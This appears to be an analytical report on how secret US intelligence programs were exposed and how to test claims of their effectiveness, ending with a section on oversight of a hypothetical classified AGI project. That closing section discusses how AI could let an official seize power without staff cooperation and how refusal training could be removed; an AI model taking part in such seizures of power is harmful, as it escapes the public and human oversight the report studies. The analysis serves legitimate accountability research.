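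| Program | Began | Exposed | Delay in years | First public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | July 1975 | 30 | Press, during a Senate inquiry |
| HTLINGUAL (CIA mail opening) | February 1953 | December 1974 | 22 | Leak to the press |
| MKUltra | April 1953 | June 1975 | 22 | Presidential commission |
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | March 1971 | 15 | Theft |
| Army surveillance of civilians | 1965 | January 1970 | 5 | Article by a former officer |
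| CHAOS (CIA files on protesters) | 1967 | December 1974 | 7 | Leak to the press |
| Stellar Wind | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 | Leak to the press |
| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | November 2005 | 4 | Leak to the press |
| FBI "exigent letters" | 2003 | March 2007 | 4 | Inspector general |
| Bulk phone records under Section 215 | May 2006 | June 2013 | 7 | Leak to the press |
| CIA bulk collection | Secret | February 2022 | Unknown | Two senators |

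The median delay for the ten programs with known start dates is about seven years, but it depends heavily on which cases are included. Without CHAOS and the exigent letters, it would be 11 years. The median is about 18 years for the six older programs and four years for the four that began in 2001 or later.

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in October 2001, as part of Stellar Wind. USA Today described a huge database of calls in May 2006, but the government would not confirm it. The delay before the collection came to light could be anything from under five years to nearly 12, depending on which dates one uses.

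None of the abuses in the table first came to light through a lawsuit or records request, probably because people have to know roughly what they are looking for before they can ask for it.

### The burglary at Media

On March 8, 1971, eight people broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, hoping the heavyweight title fight between Joe Frazier and Muhammad Ali would be a distraction. According to KQED, they wanted to find out whether persistent rumors of spies in the peace and civil rights movements were true. They sent the stolen files to newspapers. The Washington Post printed them, while The New York Times and others returned their copies to the FBI, according to WHYY's *After exposing FBI's agenda against left in '71, burglars leave the shadows*.

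The Post's first story, by Betty Medsger, appeared on March 24. One stolen paper bore the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and Hoover ended the program the next month. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, asked the government what the word meant and sued when it refused to release the records. He won the case, *Stern v. Richardson* (Parker, 1973), and that December he broadcast what he had learned. The Senate's investigators published a full account in 1976.

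Officials were slow to disclose the abuses. In June 1974 the senators who oversaw the FBI unanimously asked Attorney General William Saxbe to hold back his department's report on COINTELPRO, according to briefing papers that the Justice Department prepared before releasing the report that November. If reporters asked whether John Mitchell, an earlier attorney general, had known that the program was over, the suggested reply was that all he had to do "was to read about it in the papers".

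The FBI never caught the burglars. Several of them came forward in 2014, when Medsger published a book about the case, and in 2021 Pennsylvania put up a historical marker to commemorate the crime, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported.

### Hersh's report

The CIA discovered many of its own abuses before any reporter did. In May 1973 its director, James Schlesinger, told employees to report anything that might have violated the agency's charter. The resulting list included CHAOS and the mail openings, but the matter lay dormant, according to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of counterintelligence. Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, briefed the chairmen of two congressional subcommittees, and neither told the public.

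On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans and that its own review had found dozens of other illegal acts, including the "surreptitious inspection of mail" (Hersh 1974, *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces*). The story surprised President Ford, who demanded an explanation from CIA Director William Colby, and Colby's report confirmed it, according to the National Security Archive. Within two months, Ford had appointed a commission and both houses of Congress had set up committees to investigate.

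Hersh could not establish whether a president had approved the spying, and he got no details of the break-ins and wiretaps. He described the spying as an operation of the Nixon years. The Church Committee, which could subpoena records, confirmed his main point but found that CHAOS had begun under Lyndon Johnson. It counted fewer files on Americans than Hersh had, but found a far larger index of names.

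### How leaks and inquiries feed each other

The investigation of SHAMROCK needed both leaks and official powers. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider describes his work as one of the committee's two staff members assigned to the NSA. The Senate staff who handled the agency's budget knew of no problems, retired employees complained about parking spaces, and the agency's briefings produced no leads.

In May 1975 Ford's commission gave the committee the CIA's list of its own abuses, which ran to about 800 pages and mentioned the NSA twice. One passage referred to an office in New York for copying telegrams. Snider asked the NSA about it. Weeks later, the agency replied that the subject was so sensitive that it would brief only the committee's two leaders, but no briefing took place.

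Newspapers began to report parts of the story in July. At the end of August, Horrock (1975) wrote in *National Security Agency Reported Eavesdropping On Most Private Cables* that the NSA was intercepting nearly all cable traffic in and out of the country. Snider thought the leak had probably come from the committee's own staff. The leak helped, because the NSA now wanted to give its side, and within weeks a retired deputy director had told him the program's history. He then questioned telegraph executives under oath. In November the committee overrode Ford's objections and published its findings, including the companies' names.

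The NSA had assured the committee that it had checked all its documents, but in March 1976 it reported that a lower-level employee had been holding a file on the program. The file showed that in 1945 the companies' lawyers had advised them against taking part.

People with inside knowledge also went to investigators. James Bamford, a Navy reservist with an NSA clearance, called the Church Committee in July 1975 to say that the agency was lying about its eavesdropping on Americans, as he recalls in The Intercept's *The NSA and Me* (2014). Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, had exposed the Army's surveillance of civilians in a magazine in January 1970, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*. He later joined the committee as an investigator.

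### What official channels found first

The CIA's mail-opening program, HTLINGUAL, shows that discovering an abuse does not necessarily end it. The agency ignored largely unfavorable internal reviews in 1960 and 1969, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Officials agreed to deny the program publicly if anyone exposed it. A former CIA employee with a senior job in the postal service could have stopped the openings, but for several years he felt bound by his secrecy agreement and did not tell the postmaster general.

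The CIA's inspector general found MKUltra's worst abuses in 1963, 12 years before the public heard of them. The Justice Department told the FISA court in January 2009 that the NSA was breaking the rules on phone records, but Americans learned of this only in 2013. In both cases, the people who discovered the problem reported it to others who were also bound to keep it secret.

The FBI's exigent letters are an exception because Congress had ordered the inspector general's review, and he published it. The CIA's bulk collection is another, though it took much longer to come to light. After the privacy board studied the program, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of the intelligence agencies in April 2021, asking them to declassify information about it. The government released their letter ten months later. It revealed that the CIA was collecting data in bulk outside FISA,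 and that even the Senate intelligence committee had not known the full extent. The public still does not know what kind of data it was or when the collection began.

### The story the Times held

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, contacted Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times in the spring of 2004 about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, according to HuffPost. Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen had a story ready that fall. WGBH (2014) reported that White House officials warned that publishing it could be catastrophic, and that the editors decided not to run it shortly before the presidential election.

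The New York Times published the story on December 16, 2005. It reported that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants on up to 500 people in the United States at any time, and disclosed that the paper had held the story for a year. Bill Keller, the executive editor, said officials had first persuaded the paper that the program's legality was settled. The paper's reporters later learned of serious doubts inside the government, and became confident they could publish without revealing methods that were still secret. Those doubts had brought the Justice Department's leaders close to resigning in March 2004, months before the paper agreed to wait.

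*Timing, book raise questions* (The Seattle Times, 2005) pointed out that Keller did not mention that Risen was about to reveal the program in a book. Journalists at The New York Times told NPR (2005) that the book had forced the editors to return to the story. Keller's explanation and theirs may both be true. Americans voted in 2004 without knowing about the program, and the only people outside government who could have told them had relied on officials' account of whether it was legal.

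### Snowden's disclosures

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave his documents to other journalists because he did not trust the Times after it had delayed the wiretapping story. The Guardian published the first, the Verizon order, on June 5, 2013. Four days later Snowden identified himself. Prosecutors charged him that month with theft and two violations of the Espionage Act. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, where he was stranded after the State Department revoked his passport. Russia made him a citizen in 2022.

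Official inquiries again followed. The privacy board and a panel appointed by President Obama both recommended that the government stop collecting phone records in bulk. The government declassified FISA court opinions that described years of violations. The Verizon order let the ACLU sue, and Congress changed the law in 2015. Judges, legislators and inspectors had already known at least part of the story but had not opened it to public debate.

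### What the leaks cost

Officials said Snowden had done grave harm. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden disputes the number. In an assessment, the Pentagon called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering", but the public version left out nearly all the supporting details.

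The public evidence is mixed on how much the leaks affected terrorist groups' communications. Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA in 2014, said that terrorist groups had changed how they communicated, but also that he was not claiming the damage was catastrophic. Two private companies studied jihadists' use of encryption that year. Recorded Future found that al-Qaeda's supporters had released new encryption tools soon after the leaks, while Flashpoint found that the leaks had little effect on how much jihadists used encryption.

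Snowden's leaks very likely did some damage, because the documents described methods of spying on foreign targets, who could then take precautions. Only the agencies the leaks embarrassed can judge how much. The harm also varied by document. The order for Americans' phone records informed a debate about their rights, but a list of foreign computers the NSA had broken into would have contributed much less to it. Snowden gave journalists both kinds of material and let them choose what to publish.

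The NSA made a similar complaint in its own history of the 1970s, which says that congressional oversight ultimately benefited the agency but that "too many sensitive operations were exposed" in the newspapers. Snider had worried that naming the telegraph companies would discourage others from helping. He later concluded that companies had continued to cooperate, with more involvement from lawyers and with written agreements. The phone companies' role in Stellar Wind supports his conclusion that cooperation survived, though their lawyers did not stop them from taking part.

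### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained through official channels, as Snowden's critics say Snowden should have done. After the September 11 attacks, Drake told his superiors and the agency's lawyers that warrantless surveillance was illegal, and he spoke to congressional investigators. He also helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine Trailblazer, an expensive NSA data system that he considered wasteful and worse for privacy than a cheaper alternative.

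The inspector general's 2004 report supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer, but the public did not see it until 2011, when it was released with most of the text blacked out. By then Drake had begun talking to a reporter at The Baltimore Sun. He said he gave her only unclassified information. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed days before trial in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing a government computer and received probation.

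Officials took Drake's complaint about waste seriously, but his complaint about surveillance went to people who had already been told that the president had approved the surveillance. Prosecutors did not charge him for using official channels, and the government can reasonably object to an employee keeping classified papers at home. But John Crane, a former official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped investigators identify Drake. If so, complaining internally was itself dangerous. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press.

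### Prosecuted and tolerated leaks

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defense information to people not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for most offenses. Courts have not let leakers defend themselves by arguing that the public benefited. The classification rules also let officials classify information even when the value of releasing it plainly exceeds the harm, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*.

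Prosecutions for leaks to the media were rare until recently. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) counted roughly a dozen in 96 years, eight of them under Obama. President Trump's first administration continued the trend. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received more than five years in prison for leaking a single report on Russian election hacking. The American Constitution Society (2017) saw the increase as a threat to accountability.

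Journalists have had much more protection than their sources, but that protection is weakening. In 2024 Julian Assange, whose website WikiLeaks had published thousands of secret files, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Espionage Act. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records.

The usual explanation for why so few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and a trial may reveal more secrets. Pozen argues that senior officials also benefit from leaks. They often plant information in the press themselves while appearing not to. If the government punished every real leak, readers would know that the unpunished ones were official messages and might trust them less. Pozen uses the word "pleaks" for the many disclosures that fall between leaks and plants, made by officials who have neither clear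 permission nor a clear prohibition. Tolerating them also keeps Congress and the press from demanding stricter limits on secrecy. Agencies can still punish people informally, such as by cutting them out of meetings.

Replying to Pozen, Sagar (2013) argued that legal, technical and political obstacles explain the lack of prosecutions better than deliberate tolerance does. Prosecutions rose under Obama, when email and phone records had made sources easier to trace, which gives this argument some support. But eight cases is still very few compared with the number of secrets that officials give reporters, which suggests that Pozen is at least partly right. Officials have most reason to tolerate leaks that serve them, however, so his theory gives little reassurance that they would tolerate one that shows their program is illegal.

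### Programs that never came to light

The table lists only exposed programs. A program that is still secret has no delay to measure, so the typical delay for all programs is probably longer than seven years, by an unknown amount. The short delays since 2001 are misleading for the same reason. If an agency began an illegal program in 2003 and kept it secret for as long as SHAMROCK, nobody outside would hear of it until 2033.

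The missing cases also make it hard to compare the ways programs come to light. Abuses that an inspector quietly stopped don't appear in the table, and neither do programs so small that nobody leaked them. SHAMROCK might have stayed hidden too. Only one lower-level manager at a time had continuing responsibility for it, and Snider had found no trace of it before he read the CIA's list.

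## Checking whether a secret program works

When a secret program comes to light, officials often defend it by saying that it has saved lives. The claim matters even if the program broke the law, because Congress may choose to legalize something that works. But the evidence usually sits in the files of the agency making the claim. An outsider can test such a claim in five steps:

1. Settle what counts as a success. Stopping a bombing, convicting someone of sending money abroad and adding a detail to a file are very different results.
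2. Find out how many cases officials examined in all, including those where the program contributed nothing.
3. Ask whether another source would have produced the same result in time.
4. Find out who chose the examples.
5. Find out who checked them, and whether the checkers could read the underlying files.

### The 54 events

In June 2013, soon after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, President Obama said the NSA's surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, put the number at 54. According to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*, he counted 42 disrupted plots and 12 people who had given terrorists material support, such as money. Thirteen had a link to the United States, 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa.

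Officials defined the NSA programs' success in different ways. ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* quotes an NSA chart, according to which the programs had "contributed to the [U.S. government's] understanding" of terrorism on 54 occasions and had often helped disrupt potential attacks. ProPublica also found that the programs were credited with foiling 54 plots or attacks in a slideshow with Alexander's name on it. New America, a think tank, quotes a speech in which Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, told the House that the programs had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times.

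Senator Patrick Leahy called the claim about 54 thwarted plots "plainly wrong" at a hearing that October, according to the transcript in emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*. According to TheBlaze (2013), Alexander agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had a link to the United States.

The total also combined two programs. Alexander had testified that Section 702 contributed to more than 90 percent of the cases. The bulk phone records collected under Section 215 could have helped only with the 13 American cases. His deputy, John Inglis, said the records had contributed to 12 of those and had come close to being decisive in one, though Alexander thought the number was two.

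The NSA did not say how many terrorism cases it had reviewed to find its 54. New America's researchers studied 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism offenses since the September 11 attacks. Bulk phone records had helped start at most 1.8 percent of the cases, and Section 702 had played a role in 4.4 percent. The Section 702 figure is probably too low, because until late 2013 prosecutors did not tell defendants when Section 702 had contributed to the evidence.

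The NSA also chose which examples to declassify, and the four it released varied in strength. The strongest was Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. According to the handout *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection*, analysts watching al-Qaeda members abroad under Section 702 noticed one of them discussing explosives with an unknown person in the United States, who turned out to be Zazi.

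Another example was much weaker. MPR News' *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013) reported that Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, told Congress surveillance had thwarted a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The Kansas City man at the center of the case pleaded guilty to sending money to al-Qaeda, but prosecutors never charged him over the alleged bomb plot. An associate had scouted the building, but the idea seems to have gone no further.

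### What the phone records achieved

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014) checked the claims about Section 215 against classified briefings and documents. It did not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found no case in which they directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

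The board thought the records had been useful mainly in two ways. They supplied more leads on the contacts of known suspects, though these leads largely duplicated what the FBI gathered itself. They also saved investigators' time by helping to show when a foreign plot had no American connection. A month earlier, a panel of outside experts appointed by Obama had reached a similar view, concluding that the government could readily have obtained the useful information with ordinary court orders.

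Two of the board's five members opposed ending the program, partly because they thought past successes were too narrow a measure of its value. A database might be worth keeping so that investigators can quickly check for accomplices right after a major attack. That is a reasonable argument for some preparation, but it would justify collecting almost any records, since nobody can show that a database will never be useful.

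The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver. The FBI had investigated him in 2003 and found no link to terrorism. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego phone number had been in contact with Somali extremists, and the FBI reopened the case and tapped his phone. A jury convicted him in 2013 of sending about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group.

Moalin appealed, and in September 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the collection of phone records had been illegal and possibly unconstitutional. The judges still upheld his conviction because they had read the classified file and concluded that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. They wrote that any different impression given by officials' public statements was inconsistent with the classified record. This reasoning preserved the conviction but undermined the government's best public example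 of the program working.

In 2020 the privacy board reviewed the narrower program that had replaced the bulk collection. The program had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports, but only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into a person after one of these reports and took no further action. The other report led it to open an investigation. By the time of the review, the NSA had shut the program down after technical problems caused the agency to receive records it had no right to. The program's legal authority expired in March 2020.

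### Did the CIA's interrogations work?

The CIA told presidents, Congress and the Justice Department that its harsh interrogations had produced intelligence it could not have obtained any other way. Senate investigators tested this claim against the 20 successes that the agency had cited most often or most prominently. This was a fair selection because it took the CIA's case at its strongest. They used the agency's own cables to work out when each piece of information had arrived and who had provided it.

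The staff concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases, the success had nothing to do with anything a prisoner said. In the others, the CIA already had the information, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began. For example, Abu Zubaydah told FBI agents in the spring of 2002 about a man later identified as José Padilla, whom officials accused of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb". The CIA did not begin waterboarding Zubaydah until August. The staff also found that seven of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the harsh methods produced no intelligence while in CIA custody.

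In its 2013 written response, the CIA conceded that some of its past statements were inaccurate or imprecise, but maintained that prisoners who underwent the methods had provided information that helped stop attacks and capture terrorists. The committee's Republican minority also defended the program's value.

The hardest case to judge is the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. The Senate staff found that in 2002 the agency had a phone number linked to the courier, and that Hassan Ghul, the prisoner who gave the most accurate account of him, did so before anyone used the harsh methods on Ghul. The CIA replied that Ghul was speculating until he underwent the methods and became more specific afterward, and that another prisoner who had undergone them was the first to describe the man as bin Laden's courier. Both accounts could be right about what each prisoner said. The Senate staff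 and the CIA disagree about which statement mattered, and the public summaries leave out too much of the cables for an outsider to decide.

John Brennan, the CIA's director, said in December 2014 that it was "unknowable" whether the agency's harsh interrogation methods had caused prisoners to give useful information. He had a point, since nobody can repeat the same interrogation with gentler methods. But if this is unknowable, the agency had no basis for telling the Justice Department's lawyers that the information was otherwise unavailable. It had made little attempt to find out at the time, and it let the psychologists who ran the interrogations help assess the results.

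### Counting the tips that led nowhere

The FBI ran a better test on Stellar Wind. It first defined a significant contribution as one that helped identify a terrorist, deport a terrorism suspect or recruit an informant. It then examined a sample of the tips it received from the program between 2001 and 2004, and found that 1.2 percent had made such a contribution. A later review of all the leads from the wiretapping between August 2004 and January 2006 found that none had. The public did not see these figures until 2015.

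The inspectors general of five agencies published a short unclassified report on the program in July 2009. Most of the leads turned out to have no connection to terrorism. Intelligence officials told the inspectors that the program was useful as one source among many, but they struggled to name specific successes. Secrecy was part of the trouble. CIA officials said that too few of their working-level staff knew about the program to make full use of it.

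A program's success rate shows how many people the FBI looked into for each useful result, which a list of successes leaves out. A program with a low rate may still be worthwhile, because one useful tip in a hundred could justify the wasted effort if it stopped a massacre.

In February 1976, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, reported on the results of the FBI's domestic intelligence work. From a sample, they estimated that only 1.3 percent of the bureau's 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974 had led to a prosecution and conviction. Because intelligence investigations aim more to prevent violence than to convict people, the auditors also looked for advance warning. They found that the FBI had learned of an activity beforehand, legal or illegal, in about 2 percent of cases. The auditors had to rely on summaries written by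 FBI staff, and the bureau had little reason to understate its results.

### The stronger case for Section 702

The evidence is much stronger for the part of the 54-events claim that rested on Section 702. The privacy board reviewed the program in July 2014 and unanimously found it valuable. In about 30 of the cases the board studied, Section 702 provided the first sign of an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 others it supported an existing investigation. Most of these cases were abroad, which helps explain why New America found so few in American courts.

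The board split three to two in its next report, in 2023, but the dissenters agreed with the majority that the country was "safer with the Section 702 program than without it", as quoted in IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. That same year, the president's intelligence advisers (the PIAB) interviewed officials, reviewed documents, and warned that historians might judge a lapse of the law to be among the worst intelligence failures of the age.

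These reviewers had read classified files, and several were willing to criticize the program harshly on other grounds. Their agreement is good evidence that Section 702 produces intelligence the government would struggle to get elsewhere.

The board's members disagreed about the FBI's searches of the collected messages for Americans. According to the Brennan Center's compilation of the majority's findings, the FBI "struggled" to give examples of the searches' unique value in criminal investigations, and the government could not name one prosecution that had resulted from them. The board also saw little to justify the relative value of nearly five million such searches. The majority wanted a court to approve each one. CyberScoop reported that the board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also wanted to require a warrant based on probable cause, but the rest of the majority did not adopt this.

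The dissenters thought the majority undervalued the searches. A count of prosecutions leaves out many of the FBI's uses for the searches, such as finding out whether foreign hackers have broken into an American company's email so that agents can warn the company. A search that returns nothing can also help by showing that a tip was false, and most of the FBI's recent searches for Americans returned no Section 702 information, according to its *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

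The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which the FBI stopped an American who had researched particular infrastructure sites for a possible attack, less than a month after first identifying him. Searches for his data contributed to the investigation. But he was already a suspect, and the public account leaves out whether agents had enough evidence to get a warrant in time. The case therefore supports having the searches, but it cannot settle whether a judge should have to approve them.

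The board's staff wrote that document and relied heavily on examples from the agencies. Its description of a foiled attack on a concert in Europe is almost word for word the one in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026), a two-page handout promoting the program. The staff also cite a set of "vignettes" that the intelligence director's office sent them. They saw classified material too, and say it included operations in which Section 702 had provided unique value. So they may well have checked the stories, but a reader cannot tell how.

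### Sixty-three percent of the president's daily brief

The government's preferred statistic is the share of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, that contain Section 702 information from the NSA. The share was 59 percent in 2022, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FISA Section 702 Fact Sheet* (2023). It was 59 percent again in 2024 and rose to 63 percent in 2025.

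A program that produced nothing of interest could hardly reach such a share year after year. But an article "contained" Section 702 information whether it was built entirely on intercepted emails or had a single sentence from Section 702 confirming what a spy and a satellite had already established. Other sources could each appear in 63 percent of the articles too, because the shares need not add up to 100.

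The percentage depends heavily on whether one counts articles or reports. According to the same handout, only 24 percent of the NSA's own intelligence reports contained Section 702 information in 2025. An article in the daily brief can combine several reports, and each added report raises the chance that the article includes such information. If every article drew on four NSA reports picked at random, the expected share of articles containing it would be 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67 percent. The brief's writers do not pick at random, but this illustration shows that the larger figure could arise even if they had no special preference for Section 702.

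The wording has begun to change, as it did with the 54 events. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government as saying that more than 60 percent of the briefing "relies on" the program, though an article can contain a piece of information without relying on it. Similarly, according to the agencies' handout, 90 percent of the synthetic-drug disruptions the CIA enabled in 2025 relied "in some way" on Section 702. The privacy board's staff say the CIA director testified earlier that year that the program was "responsible for" 90 percent of such successes. Both versions count only successes, so neither shows how often the information produced no result.

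The 63 percent figure also doesn't measure whether an article was accurate or changed a decision, or how much the program reduces privacy. Most importantly, it covers the whole program, while much of the argument in Congress is about searches for Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who told Sledge in November 2026 that he had never felt so close to real reform, wants to keep a surveillance program with stronger protections for Americans. If searches required a warrant, the program could still collect foreigners' messages, and most of the material in the daily brief may come from those messages without any search for an American.

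Collection has continued since the law lapsed, so the lapse has not been a test of the program's value either. Better evidence on the searches would be fairly easy to gather. The Justice Department already audits every FBI search for an American, so its auditors could also record what each search found, whether the FBI had the information from another source, and whether the agent could have obtained a warrant first.

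## How a classified AGI project would differ from an intelligence agency

COINTELPRO, MKUltra and Stellar Wind belonged to agencies that investigate people, collect intelligence or act covertly. Since 2024, advisers to Congress and AI researchers have discussed a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. If the government classified such a project, run alone or with private companies, many of the checks on intelligence agencies would also apply to it. But the project would differ from those agencies in ways that weaken most of these checks and strengthen a few.

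### What people have proposed

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They wanted multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a "DX" rating, which would put the program's orders ahead of nearly everyone else's. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He also compared the program to Apollo, which was public, so the proposal leaves open whether the work would be secret.

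Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, probably under a joint venture between the companies and the government. This could still happen on schedule, but it is not inevitable. Armed forces also depend on electricity and computing, which governments mostly buy from private industry. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a scenario and notes that most AI development is private.

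### What the government has now

No single classified AGI project is publicly known as of early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since the public didn't know about the atomic bomb project in 1943 either. The government has several AI bodies and programs that someone could mistake for a classified AGI project because of their names or secrecy.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay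 Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests that it will build AI itself.

A September order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone. By late November the office's website named only two of its leaders. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven, the military's main AI system for command and battlefield intelligence.

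The government has been more secretive about how it tests companies' models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told officials to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order calls this access voluntary and doesn't authorize a licensing requirement.

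Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government produced 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 it withheld in full all 30 records responding to a narrower request, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the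 month before.

The framework is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because the public knows it exists and roughly what it is for. But the group also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority. Without those records, outsiders cannot check whether the program is as voluntary in practice as the order says.

The closest thing to groundwork for an AGI project is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. It lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products don't meet their needs, orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, and promises a classified annex. Most of it, however, concerns adopting commercial models quickly. One aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. A government with a large secret lead in AI would have less reason to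 set that aim, though the memorandum's drafters might not have known about every compartmented program.

### How the project would compare

| Feature | Intelligence agency | Classified AGI project | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Many people who can object, resign or leak | A small team directing AI systems | Harder |
| Harm | Often falls on particular people | May be a risk that everyone shares | Harder |
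| Law | Statutes on surveillance and covert action | No statute written for it | Harder |
| Reasoning | Secret, but officials can testify about it | Secret, and partly unclear even to developers | Harder |
| Pace | Methods often last for years | Abilities change within months | Harder |
| Physical size | A wiretap needs little space or power | Large data centers | Easier |
| Outside comparison | Usually none | Commercial AI models | Easier |
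| Records | Whatever people choose to write down | Software can log every instruction and output | Easier |

The three advantages in the table help only if someone outside the project can inspect the sites, run the tests and read the logs, while most of the disadvantages would exist from the start.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Secret programs have needed many people to cooperate, which gave some of those people the power to resist. Bush changed Stellar Wind in 2004 because the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI were ready to resign. Of the 11 programs whose exposure can be traced, leaks to the press first exposed five, including Stellar Wind.

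An AGI project would at first depend heavily on its researchers, who are scarce and could easily find other work, so they might have more leverage than CIA officers ever did. But each task they automated would reduce that leverage, and they would have the least when the system was most powerful. Aschenbrenner writes that an executive at a private company who used AI to seize power wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true of an official in charge of a government project.

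Security measures could weaken the researchers' position further. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". These measures might be necessary to keep foreign spies from stealing the system, but they would also make it harder for researchers to resign in protest or talk to a reporter.

AI systems might replace some of the lost resistance if their developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. The people running the project would decide whether to do this, and they could also train the refusals away. NSPM-11 requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Commanders have good reason to want that guarantee, but it also means that a supplier who discovered an abuse could not respond by switching the system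 off.

### Harm without a plaintiff, and no law to break

COINTELPRO's targets and the people drugged under MKUltra were particular victims, though many never learned what had happened to them. An AGI project could also harm particular people, for instance by training its system on their private messages, but some of its most serious dangers would have no particular victim. If managers skipped a safety test to save three months and this raised the chance of a catastrophic accident, everyone would be at slightly greater risk, but nobody could show the concrete, personal and imminent injury that the Supreme Court required in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*.

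A plaintiff would also need a law that the project had broken. FISA would apply if the project used AI to wiretap people in the United States. But no comparable statute requires officials to seek a judge's approval before they train a powerful model, copy it or give it control of other systems.

The rules that do exist come from the executive branch, which can replace them. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact AI systems. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, suggested publishing summaries of these inventories. Eleven months after the review appeared, NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and ordered a new governance policy in its place.

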